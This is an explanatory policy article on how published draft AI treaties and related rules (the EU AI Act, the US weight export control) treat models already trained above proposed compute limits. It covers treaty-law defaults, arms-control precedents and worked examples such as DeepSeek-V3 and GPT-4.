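# How published draft AI treaties treat models already trained above their proposed limits

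## What do draft AI treaties limit, and which models are already above the limits?

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published several draft treaties and treaty proposals that would stop anyone, anywhere, from training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation. Their main purpose is to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at all mental work, until somebody knows how to build it safely. None of these texts is in force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, grant that the political will for their own agreement does not yet exist. (Their text is the MIRI draft below, after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they work.)

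Companies have already trained dozens of models with more computation than the lower of the proposed limits would allow, and anyone can download some of them. A ban on training above a limit does not, by itself, cover models that have already been trained. A treaty can leave these models alone, ban further work on them, or ban people from keeping them. Here, an "existing model" is one whose training ended before the agreement entered into force (became binding on its parties).

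### Compute, weights and what comes after training

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring how far the output is from what the developer wants, and adjusting the weights slightly. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros and 10^25 is ten times as much.

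Unlike FLOP, FLOP/s (operations per second) measures how fast hardware works, regardless of how long it runs. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s need around a week for a training run of 10^22 FLOP. At that pace, the same chips would need about two years for 10^24 FLOP and about two thousand years for 10^27, so the largest runs occupy whole data centres.

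Drafters limit compute because a developer can count a model's training operations in advance, while nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do before it exists. Compute is also a fair guide to capability, since models trained with more of it tend to score higher on standard tests. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives this link as one reason regulators increasingly use compute limits.

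Developers often do post-training, which is any training after a model's first large training run. It can use worked examples of a particular task, for instance, or reinforcement learning, in which the developer's software rewards good answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training its earlier model V3. Inference means running a trained model to get outputs, without changing its weights. Hosting means keeping a model on one's own computers so that others can use or download it. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without the developer's help or knowledge.

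Training a model costs far more than copying its weights. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, revised and expanded in 2025) treats hardware as a core tool of AI governance partly because software spreads easily and costs almost nothing to reproduce. A limit on training compute applies at the expensive stage, but once training is over, the weights are a file that can be copied cheaply.

### Six acts that a treaty can restrict

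It helps to separate what people do with models into six acts, since a treaty can forbid any of them without the others.

- Training a new model. Near the frontier this takes thousands of specialised chips, so it is the easiest of the six to notice.
- Training an existing model further. This usually takes much less compute than the first run, and it can add abilities that the model lacked.
- Holding weights. A company that has withdrawn a model from sale but kept the file is still doing this, and so is a student with a copy on a hard drive.
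- Running a model, whether for oneself or for paying customers.
- Hosting a model for others. A cloud company may host a model that it neither trained nor uses.
- Transferring or publishing weights. This covers a private sale to one buyer as well as a release to the whole world, and nobody can take back a public release.

The treaty texts use different terms, which only roughly match these. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the limit. Possession clearly means holding a model, and use means running it. Deployment presumably includes hosting, though the treaty does not define the word, and it is debatable whether "development" includes a small amount of post-training on a finished model. The central ban in the MIRI draft is narrower, applying to training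 runs, with a separate, lower limit for post-training.

These differences matter most for existing models, because they determine whether anyone may still hold or run them. They matter little for a model that nobody has trained yet, since a ban on training it would leave nothing to hold or run unless someone broke the ban.

### The limits side by side

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) and found that four specify a compute limit. The four include *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and several co-authors, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 white paper by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues on how to build a "pause button" for AI. The table below adds Miotti's 2023 treaty, which was not among the eight. "Training limit" means the level above which training is forbidden; Miotti's term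 is the Moratorium Threshold and the MIRI draft's is the Strict Threshold.

| Text | Training limit | Lower tier |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 compute-cap treaty | 10^24 FLOP | Regulation of development and use above 10^21 FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Approval and monitoring of training above 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | None specified |
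| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^25 FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^25 FLOP |

The first two rows come from the treaties' articles, and the other three follow Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. For Al Ramiah and colleagues' white paper, the comparison lists 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit, above which training is prohibited. But the white paper's discussion of thresholds gives 10^25 only as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals cite, an "initial ceiling" that would trigger closer scrutiny when a developer crosses it. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the later classification may well reflect what the group intended. Still, it is safer to read the number as an illustration than as a worked-out treaty term.

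The bans proposed in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* start at 10^27 FLOP. They are easy to confuse with the licensing tier, which starts lower and allows training with permission. A policy brief by the campaign organisation ControlAI, for instance, proposes requiring a licence to train above 10^25 FLOP.

The drafts also don't all count operations in the same way. Miotti's treaty defines a FLOP as an operation at 32-bit precision. Developers now do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster and less exact, and the treaty has no rule for converting between formats. Read literally, it might not count most of a modern training run. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by using either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the actual number in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. The two limits of 10^24 in the table are therefore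 similar, but the same model could have a different total under each.

The appendix to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* uses a broader definition of training compute, which includes all the computation that went into a neural network, including data preparation and fine-tuning. The count is recursive, so if developers train a model on text that another AI model wrote, the computation behind that text counts too, back to the point where a human made a significant change to it. A model's total could therefore be considerably higher by this method than by the usual estimates, which count only the training itself.

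The MIRI draft would also let its technical body authorise training above the limit for uses the body considers safe. The draft's examples include self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

### Known models against the limits

Many developers do not publish enough to calculate the compute used to train their models, so most public figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates compute in three main ways. If it knows the number of weights and the amount of training data, it calculates compute from those, using a rule of thumb for standard language models of six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of data. If it knows the chips used and how long they ran, it calculates compute from the hardware. Otherwise, it infers compute by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute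 is known.

The last method is rough. When Epoch AI tried it on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the estimate from test scores was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above a 10^25 limit, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. An inspector could count the operations of a new run as it happened, but would have to reconstruct an existing model's total from old records, if the developer had kept them and was willing to hand them over.

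For many well-known models, the uncertainty doesn't affect whether they exceed the lowest limit. According to the MIRI draft, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. All three are open-weight models above 10^24 FLOP and below 10^25.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, some twenty times the limit Miotti proposed that year. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, is also above the 10^25 threshold. xAI's Grok-3 has the highest estimate in Epoch's list of the largest models, at 4.6 × 10^26, which is 460 times the lowest training limit in the table and a little under half of the highest.

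Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Epoch AI's list, whose newest entries also date from mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Eight of these have no numerical compute estimate; Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. It names another 22 models that are probably below 10^25 FLOP but might not be. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were likely above 10^23 FLOP. Miotti's treaty would regulate or prohibit all of them.

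These counts are probably too low for a treaty's purposes. They leave out unannounced models, and Epoch AI counts a base model and all models post-trained from it as one entry. V3 and R1 therefore share an entry, as do all variants of Llama 3.1-405B. That is sensible for tracking large training runs, but a ban on holding or hosting models would apply to every copy of every variant.

### What follows from the height of the limit

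Drafters who set the limit at 10^24 have to address 50 to 100 existing models, or accept whatever leaving them out implies. Fewer models are above 10^25, but they include GPT-4 and at least one very capable model that is already on computers all over the world. The limit of 10^27 was above every estimate in Epoch AI's list when *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* proposed it in 2025, so their proposed bans on training covered no existing model, as far as anyone could tell from published figures.

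Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit because, they argue, nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous, while setting it too low would only mean forgoing some useful technology. They also want a margin for better algorithms, citing an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, after two years a developer could use 10^24 FLOP to reach roughly the capability that took 9 × 10^24 at the start, which is more compute than was used to train any of the three open-weight models in their examples. By the time a treaty takes effect, models trained within the limit may therefore be about as capable as today's models above it.

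The number of models above the high limit of 10^27 FLOP when the treaty enters into force is what matters, regardless of when the limit was proposed. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 4.6 a year. At that rate, starting from Grok-3 in February 2025, the largest run would have passed 10^27 FLOP in the second half of that year. This is an extrapolation, and Grok-3 may have been ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's list includes no closed frontier models from 2026, so it doesn't show whether any of them exceeds the limit. Its projections for 10^26 FLOP give some idea of the pace. It projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

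An existing model can also end up above a limit if the limit is lowered. Miotti's treaty provides for a yearly review, and according to its summary, the threshold is expected to come down as algorithms improve. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can propose changes, and in urgent cases its director can impose one immediately for thirty days. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the limit regularly. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP under a limit of 10^24, and a year later the parties lower the limit to 5 × 10^23. The model is now above the limit, although the company trained it lawfully. A draft does not cover this case if it defines existing models by the date the treaty enters into force, or if it decides what happens to older models only once, at the start.

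## What happens to existing models if a treaty does not mention them?

A treaty can restrict existing models without mentioning them. Whether it does depends largely on which acts it forbids, because the default rule in treaty law applies differently to a finished training run than to a model file someone still has.

### The default in treaty law

Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 treaty about how other treaties work, sets the default rule. Unless the parties intended otherwise, a treaty does not bind a state in relation to acts that took place, or situations that ended, before the treaty entered into force for that state. The wording goes back to the 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts.

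The commentary illustrates the rule with the 1952 Ambatielos case. Greece wanted to bring a claim under a 1926 treaty over acts from 1922 and 1923, arguing that an older treaty with similar provisions had been in force at the time. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument because nothing in the 1926 treaty required it to be interpreted retroactively.

A situation that began before entry into force and still exists afterwards, however, "will be caught by the provisions of the treaty". The International Law Commission did not consider this retroactive, since the treaty applies only to what exists while it is in force. The commentary cites the case of De Becker, a Belgian journalist convicted of collaborating with the German occupiers before the European Convention on Human Rights bound Belgium. The conviction was a completed act, but the sentence also barred him from journalism,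 and the bar was still in effect. The European Commission of Human Rights therefore agreed to consider his complaint.

The parties can also choose to make a treaty retroactive, and sometimes the nature of the treaty is enough to show that they did. In the Mavrommatis case of 1924, an international court held that a protocol protecting concessions granted earlier by the Ottoman authorities also covered violations that took place before the protocol existed. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the protocol would have failed to protect the concessions when they most needed it. The same argument would be hard to make about a ban on training AI models, because the ban can prevent future training without applying to past training. Negotiators who want to cover completed training runs should therefore write that into the text.

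Whether a model counts as existing depends on when the treaty enters into force for each state. If a country joins three years late, any model its companies finished training in those three years is an existing model under that country's obligations. Without a separate cut-off date, a government could gain by waiting to join.

### One model under two bans

Suppose a treaty with a training limit of 10^24 FLOP enters into force on 1 January 2030. A company in a member state finished training a model using 5 × 10^24 FLOP on 1 January 2029 and has sold access to it since.

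If the treaty bans only the "development" of models above the limit, the default rule excludes the training run because it is already complete. The company can keep the weights, run the model and go on selling access. If the run had still been under way on 1 January 2030, the company would have had to stop it, even if it was legal when it started.

Further training of the finished model is a new act, so the default rule does not protect it. Whether it is forbidden depends on how the treaty counts compute. If the limit applies to a model's total, even an hour of fine-tuning would be forbidden, because the model is already at five times the limit. If only the new training counts, the company could add almost 10^24 FLOP.

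Now suppose the treaty bans "possession" instead. The company still has the weights on 1 January 2030, so the ban covers this continuing situation from that day, even though the treaty has no clause about existing models. The company did nothing wrong by holding the model during 2029, but the state must make it give up the weights, probably by deleting them. If the company had deleted every copy in December 2029, the ban would have nothing to apply to.

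A ban on use would have much the same effect on the company's business, since each run of the model after the treaty takes effect is a new act. The company could keep the file but could not run it. The effect of a ban on transfer depends on how the company distributed the model. If it published the weights in 2029, the publication and that year's downloads are already complete, but a website that still offers the file in 2030 is making new transfers.

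Treaties bind states, and a state would normally need a domestic law to bind a company. Such a law could punish people for keeping weights after a certain date without punishing them for anything they did earlier. But the state might owe the company compensation for losing a valuable asset, or have to give it time to move its customers to another model. The default rule provides for neither, which is a practical reason to deal with existing models explicitly, even in a treaty whose wording already covers them.

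### What arms-control negotiators did about existing weapons

Arms-control negotiators have had to deal with the same problem, and they have often written special provisions for weapons that already existed.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five states that qualified could keep their weapons, though they undertook to negotiate towards disarmament, and all other parties had to forgo them. The cut-off date had passed eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no state could rush to qualify. An AI treaty could also use a past date, to avoid rewarding companies that hurry to finish training before it takes effect.

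The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the battleships and battlecruisers that each of five powers could keep, and required the United States, Britain and Japan to scrap or otherwise dispose of their others, including unfinished ones. Scher and colleagues cite naval limits and the later START treaties on nuclear arms as precedents for the MIRI draft. Such a list only works if the parties know what exists. That was feasible for battleships, which are few and very large, but would be much harder for copies of a file.

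Under Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, states agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, retain or transfer chemical weapons. The ban on retaining them would already have covered existing stocks, because holding them is a continuing situation. The article also adds a separate duty to destroy them, and other articles require declarations, set deadlines and provide for inspections. Even so, the United States did not finish destroying its declared stockpile until 2023.

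Negotiators can also leave the question open. In March 1995 the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon reported to the Conference on Disarmament on a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons, chiefly plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Some states wanted the treaty to cover existing stocks as well as future production, and others didn't. The mandate let them raise the matter during the negotiations. Thirty years later there was still no treaty, partly because of this disagreement. Pakistan has objected that banning only new production would lock in India's larger stock. A country whose companies have trained no models above the limit might well object on similar grounds to a ban that covers only new training.

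### The EU AI Act gives older models more time

The European Union's AI Act, a binding regulation rather than a treaty, has an explicit rule for older models. Its threshold of 10^25 FLOP triggers extra duties instead of a ban. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Act presumes a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The provider, the company that supplies the model, must then test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can try to rebut the presumption but must supply the evidence.

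A general-purpose model is one that can competently do many different tasks. The European Commission's rough test is training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. On the figures given earlier, DeepSeek-V3 passes this test but is below the systemic-risk threshold, while Llama 3.1-405B is above both. A provider that publishes the weights under a free licence is exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model counts as a systemic risk.

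These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For models placed on the EU market before that date, Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply. In *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (GPAI means general-purpose AI), the law firm Simmons & Simmons called this grandfathering, which means exempting what existed before a rule took effect. The exemption is temporary, since the older models must meet the same obligations by the 2027 deadline.

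Unlike most training bans, the Act also separates old models from new ones by when the provider first supplied them in the EU, for instance as a download or through a cloud service, not by when training ended. If a company had finished a model by August 2025 but released it a month later, it did not get the extra two years. The European Commission asked companies in this position to contact its AI Office about any difficulty in complying. The Commission could not fine them or order changes before August 2026, but the duties already applied. A company that merely keeps an old model on its servers, without offering it to anyone or using it in a product, has not placed it on the market, so the transitional rule has little bearing on what a treaty should do about holding weights.

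### Retraining an old model

Some duties are hard to meet for a model that already exists. A provider must publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law, but it may no longer have full records of the data it used several years ago. The guidelines therefore do not require providers of older models to retrain them or make them "unlearn" particular data, which means altering a trained model to remove that data's influence.

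The European Commission applies this relief only where the provider cannot undo past actions, information about the training data is missing, or recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify the gap. This is a sensible compromise for a transparency law, because an incomplete record still has some value. It is less useful as a precedent for a treaty meant to keep dangerous models out of use, because disclosing a gap in a model's records does not make the model less capable.

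Under the guidelines, further training by the original provider does not normally create a new model. A model's "lifecycle" begins with its first large training run and includes everything the provider later does to it. The European Commission states that the transitional rule covers older models throughout this lifecycle. So a company could apparently release a model in 2024, use reinforcement learning to make it considerably more capable in 2026, and still have until August 2027 to comply. A treaty that borrowed this definition would exempt existing models and any later versions their developers trained from them, unless it included a separate rule on post-training.

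### When somebody else modifies the model

If another company modifies a model, it can become the provider of a new one. The European Commission uses a rough test for this, which is whether the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. If C is the original training compute and M is the compute used for the modification, the test is

M > C / 3.

A third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute is about 10^24 FLOP, so an outside company that used more than this to modify the model would become a provider. R1's estimated training compute exceeds V3's by roughly the same amount. The test did not apply to R1 because DeepSeek made it itself, but an outsider doing the same work would have been near the threshold. For Llama 3.1-405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Somebody could therefore use ten times the lowest training limit in the draft treaties to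 modify Llama, and the Commission would still not normally regard them as its provider.

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

The European Commission chose a relative test because training on a given amount of data takes more compute if the model is larger, so a fixed number would be stricter for people making the same kind of change to a large model. The relative test is a reasonable way to share out paperwork, and the Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach. It is a weaker guide to danger, because a small amount of post-training can remove safeguards, and the most heavily trained models can undergo the most modification before anyone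 new becomes responsible. The guidelines allow for changes in the approach as modifications grow. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification. But if the original model counted as a systemic risk, so does the modified one, and the modifier takes on the associated duties, including notifying the Commission. The extra time for older models would presumably not apply to a modified model that its new provider first released after August 2025.

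### The 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act in July 2026 but left Article 111(3) unchanged. The amended text, in force since 27 July and reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, still sets a deadline of 2 August 2027 for older general-purpose models. According to an independent guide to the changes, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments did not roll back anything already in force, which would include the duties for providers of these models.

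The treatment of AI systems, meaning the products that people build with models, did change. High-risk systems, such as certain tools for biometric identification, get something closer to true grandfathering. The relevant rules begin to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and they cover a system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Providers of older systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video have only until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial.

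This grandfathering does not cover the practices that the Act bans in Article 5. The European Parliament and Council added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Using a system for this purpose after that date is illegal, however old the system is. The EU has given existing products extra time to meet documentation and safety requirements, but much less protection where it considers the use itself unacceptable. A treaty that bans the use of models above a certain limit would resemble these bans more than the rules for general-purpose models.

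Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can require them to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. Withdrawal could be quite effective for a model that runs only on its provider's servers, but if the weights are public, the provider can do little more than take down its own download page.

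### The US control on weights

In January 2025 the US government tried a different approach, regulating weights directly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". A closed-weight model is one whose weights are not published, and a dual-use model has both civilian and military uses. The threshold was 10^26 training operations.

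The rule used training compute to determine which models it covered, but it restricted their export, not their training. A developer could train, keep and run a model of any size in the United States without a licence under this rule, but in many cases it would have needed one to send the weights abroad. This included models trained before the rule took effect, since sending the weights afterwards would be a new act.

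Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, for example, is well above the threshold. xAI released it in February 2025 without publishing the weights. BIS (2025) had given exporters until 15 May, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of the rule. From then on, the control would have applied to exports of Grok-3's weights, even though xAI had already finished training the model.

The rule did not cover open-weight models, so a developer could apparently avoid the control by publishing the weights. A treaty meant to stop capable models from spreading could not safely copy this exemption.

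The control never took practical effect. In May 2025, shortly before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the whole rule, which also restricted exports of AI chips. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised to replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule is therefore a precedent for drafting a restriction on existing weights, but no one has experience enforcing it.

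## Which drafts forbid holding and using existing models?

The clearest ban on keeping existing models is in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, a compute-cap treaty that Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, an independent researcher, in November 2023. It has no clause about existing models, but it bans possessing or using models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, which would cover existing models above that limit from the day it took effect. Some campaigners have gone further and demanded that governments destroy existing models.

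### The articles are broader than the summary

The three rules in Article II of the treaty all cover more than development. The paper's abstract, however, describes the treaty's main provision as "a ban on the development of AI systems" above a compute threshold, and the summary printed before the treaty is similar. Neither mentions holding or running a model.

| Provision | Models covered | What states must do |
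|---|---|---|
| Article II(1) | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibit development, deployment, transfer, possession and use |
| Article II(2) | Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP | Regulate development and use |
| Article II(4) | Human-level AI, superintelligence and other "highly dangerous" systems, whatever their compute | Prohibit development and use |

If states adopted this text, the articles would bind them but the summary would not, because it is part of the paper, not the treaty. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's terms, in context and in the light of its purpose. They can use outside material, such as drafting records, to confirm that meaning, or to settle it if the text is ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. The term "possession" is not ambiguous, but a government that wanted its companies to keep their models could argue that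 outlawing dozens of products in everyday use without specifying how to withdraw them would be absurd. It could also point to the preamble, which counts as context and is mostly about the creation of new systems. But the preamble also recognises a risk from "human misuse", and people can misuse existing models, so this argument would probably fail.

A second version of the paper, from September 2025, is listed under Miotti's name alone. It keeps the same ban and limits and still has no rule for the transition, although many more models were above the limit by then.

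### Models below the limit

Under Article II(2), any "entity" that develops or uses a model between the two thresholds must show that it follows appropriate regulations and safeguards. The treaty's examples include information security, risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and third-party audits. Taken literally, this applies to customers as well as developers. A hospital that runs a downloaded model to summarise patients' notes would have to show its safeguards. A student might have to as well, because the treaty does not define "entity".

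This tier also starts very low, at 10^21 operations, which a single H100 could perform in about eleven days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume in the MIRI draft. Article II(2) does not cover possession, so it places no duties on someone who keeps a model from this tier without running it.

Article II(4) has no compute limit, so it could apply to existing models regardless of how much compute was used to train them. The treaty defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks, without being confined to a narrow field. It provides no test for this and does not appoint anyone to decide, so one government might conclude that a chatbot already on sale qualifies while another disagrees. If a model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did qualify, its owner could lawfully keep the file but not run it.

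### When the limit falls

Article III provides for a yearly review of the limit but sets no schedule for lowering it. It mentions better algorithms and new prompting techniques (ways of wording users' instructions to a model) as reasons to expect that dangerous AI will need less compute.

Suppose the parties cut the limit to a third of its previous level each year, to match the estimate of algorithmic progress that the MIRI draft cites. The limit would be 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. After a little over six years it would reach 10^21, where regulation starts under the original text. OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020. A university that had downloaded a model trained with that much compute could keep it after the first cut but would have to get rid of it after the second, even if it had passed every audit and never changed the model.

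Applying a lowered limit to existing models is harder to justify than applying it to new training. Lowering the limit offsets improvements in training algorithms, but those improvements don't make already trained models more capable. Better prompting can improve an old model, and post-training can improve it a lot. Even so, it would be more sensible to judge each model by the limit in force when its training ended, and to have a separate procedure for old models that turn out to be dangerous.

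It is also unclear who would lower the limit. Article III gives the yearly review to a conference of the parties, but the treaty does not specify what majority it would need. Under Article VI, an international agency would adjust both thresholds, but the parties would first have to negotiate to create it. The agency could also lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. If the ban were lifted, a company that had deleted its only copies of a model could not get them back.

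### Monitoring and emergencies

The treaty's implementation provisions are mostly about training. Under Article V, states must report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, and inspectors must be able to check that nobody is using it to develop models above the limit. The treaty does not define a large concentration, as a reader pointed out in an online discussion of the draft. It also does not require anyone to declare which models they hold, keep a register of weights or report what their computers are running. But Article V commits the parties to negotiate a protocol for independent investigators, which could in principle cover weights too.

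The treaty's whistleblower protection is similarly narrow, since it defines a whistleblower as someone who reports unlawful or dangerous "development practices". An engineer who reported that her employer had secretly kept a banned model, without training it further, might not qualify. A ban on possession would probably depend heavily on such reports, because an unused model is hard for outsiders to detect.

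Only Article IV has a practical measure aimed at finished models. It requires states to develop and regularly test emergency plans to halt dangerous training or stop a dangerous model from spreading. Its example for finished models is withdrawing access to the application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send requests to a model on its provider's servers. This would work for a closed model such as GPT-4, but it would not affect anyone running a downloaded model on their own machines.

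Article II(1) already forbids providers to offer API access to models above 10^24 FLOP, so a state that obeyed the treaty would have closed these services at the start. The emergency power would be more useful against a provider that broke the ban, or for a model below the limit that proved more dangerous than expected.

### DeepSeek-V3 on the day the treaty takes effect

Whether users could keep DeepSeek-V3 depends on how the parties count operations. Its training took about three times the limit if every operation counts, but the treaty counts 32-bit operations, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit precision. If four 8-bit operations counted as one 32-bit operation, and all the training were in 8-bit, V3's total would be 7.5 × 10^23, which is below the limit. Its users could then keep it, but they would have duties under Article II(2). The counting method makes no difference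 for Llama 3.1-405B, because even a quarter of its total would be far above the limit.

If the parties agree to count every operation equally, V3 is above the limit. The treaty enters into force 60 days after the second state ratifies it, and a state that joins later is bound 30 days after it deposits its ratification. Governments would need national laws in place by the date the treaty binds them.

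A cloud company that sells access to V3 would have to stop, because selling access is both deployment and use. Keeping the weights on a backup server would be possession, and selling them to a company abroad would be transfer. But the company could legally have sent them abroad the week before the treaty took effect, and most countries might still be outside the treaty because only two states have to ratify it. The treaty would not affect DeepSeek itself unless China joined.

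A ministry would be in the same position, because Article II(1) covers both military and civilian systems. A defence ministry could not keep V3 on an isolated network, nor could a government safety institute keep it for research. Taken literally, the article would even prevent the police from storing a seized copy as evidence. The treaty provides no exceptions for such cases, though national authorities would surely want them. Article VI assigns the future agency to research very powerful AI systems, but does not specify whether the ban would apply to the models it studies.

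A private person might have V3 on a hard drive. The file is about 700 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary external drive, although running the full model at a useful speed takes much more expensive hardware. The treaty has no exemption for private or non-commercial copies, or for holders who don't know how much compute went into the model. The state would have to make this person's possession illegal, but it could choose the penalty and could presumably excuse someone who had forgotten about the file. Verifying that the person had deleted it is a separate problem.

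People often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper machines. A compressed copy of V3 would presumably still be above the limit, because it depends on the original training. It is less clear whether a small model trained separately on V3's answers would be, because the treaty does not specify whether the compute behind the training data counts.

### No deadline, destruction procedure or exemption

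The closing articles cover disputes, ratification, withdrawal and the languages of the treaty. They set no deadline for giving up existing models, and they provide no procedure for destroying them or compensation for their owners. Miotti names the Chemical Weapons Convention as one of the treaty's templates, and the two lists of forbidden acts are similar, but the AI treaty omits the convention's rules for destroying existing stocks.

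A state could try to exempt itself through a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes some of its obligations under a treaty. The Vienna Convention allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they would defeat its purpose. The draft has no article on reservations, so a government could ratify it while reserving the right to let companies keep models trained before that date. Other parties could object that this defeats the treaty's purpose, and the government would probably respond by citing the passages that are only about development. A government that joined without a reservation could still withdraw with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Its citizens could then download the open-weight models again from a country outside the treaty.

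Readers who commented on the draft online had other concerns. One thought that the promise to share the benefits of safe AI globally might put some countries off, and asked what negotiations to end an AI arms race would involve. Another comment was about the Multinational AGI Consortium, a proposed international research body that the compute cap would not bind. Miotti had also helped to write that proposal. The treaty does not mention the consortium, and the commenter wanted to keep it that way, arguing that an AI that escapes control is equally dangerous whoever built it. This argument is about building new systems and has less force for existing models, because a model that people have used for several years without disaster is less of an unknown, even if they could still misuse or improve it.

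### Stop AI's demand to destroy models

Stop AI, a protest group based in San Francisco, explicitly demands the destruction of existing models, which Miotti's treaty only implies. Its undated proposal asks governments to make AI companies "destroy any existing general-purpose AI model" and to permanently ban the development of such models. It defines a general-purpose model as one at least as capable as GPT-4. Press coverage has concentrated on the proposed development ban. The Register's *We meet the protesters who want to ban Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) covered the group's campaign for a permanent ban on AGI, and UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) described its goal as a binding international ban on development.

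As a first step, Stop AI wants governments to immediately destroy any neural network (the type of program behind current AI models) trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. This includes GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B, but not DeepSeek-V3. Stop AI's wider demand would still cover V3, because it is at least as capable as the original GPT-4. The compute limit alone would leave more existing models in place than Miotti's treaty would, even though Stop AI's language is harsher.

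Stop AI then proposes lowering the cap to 10^12 FLOP in anticipation of better algorithms. An H100 chip performs that many operations in about a thousandth of a second. A common beginners' exercise, training a network with 300,000 weights on ten passes through 60,000 images of handwritten digits, would slightly exceed the cap. Stop AI compares the cap with the power of IBM's Watson, the computer that won Jeopardy! in 2011, which it puts at 80 teraFLOPS. But that figure is a speed, at which Watson would perform 10^12 operations in an eightieth of a second. The group may have confused operations with operations per second, in which case the cap is far stricter than it intended.

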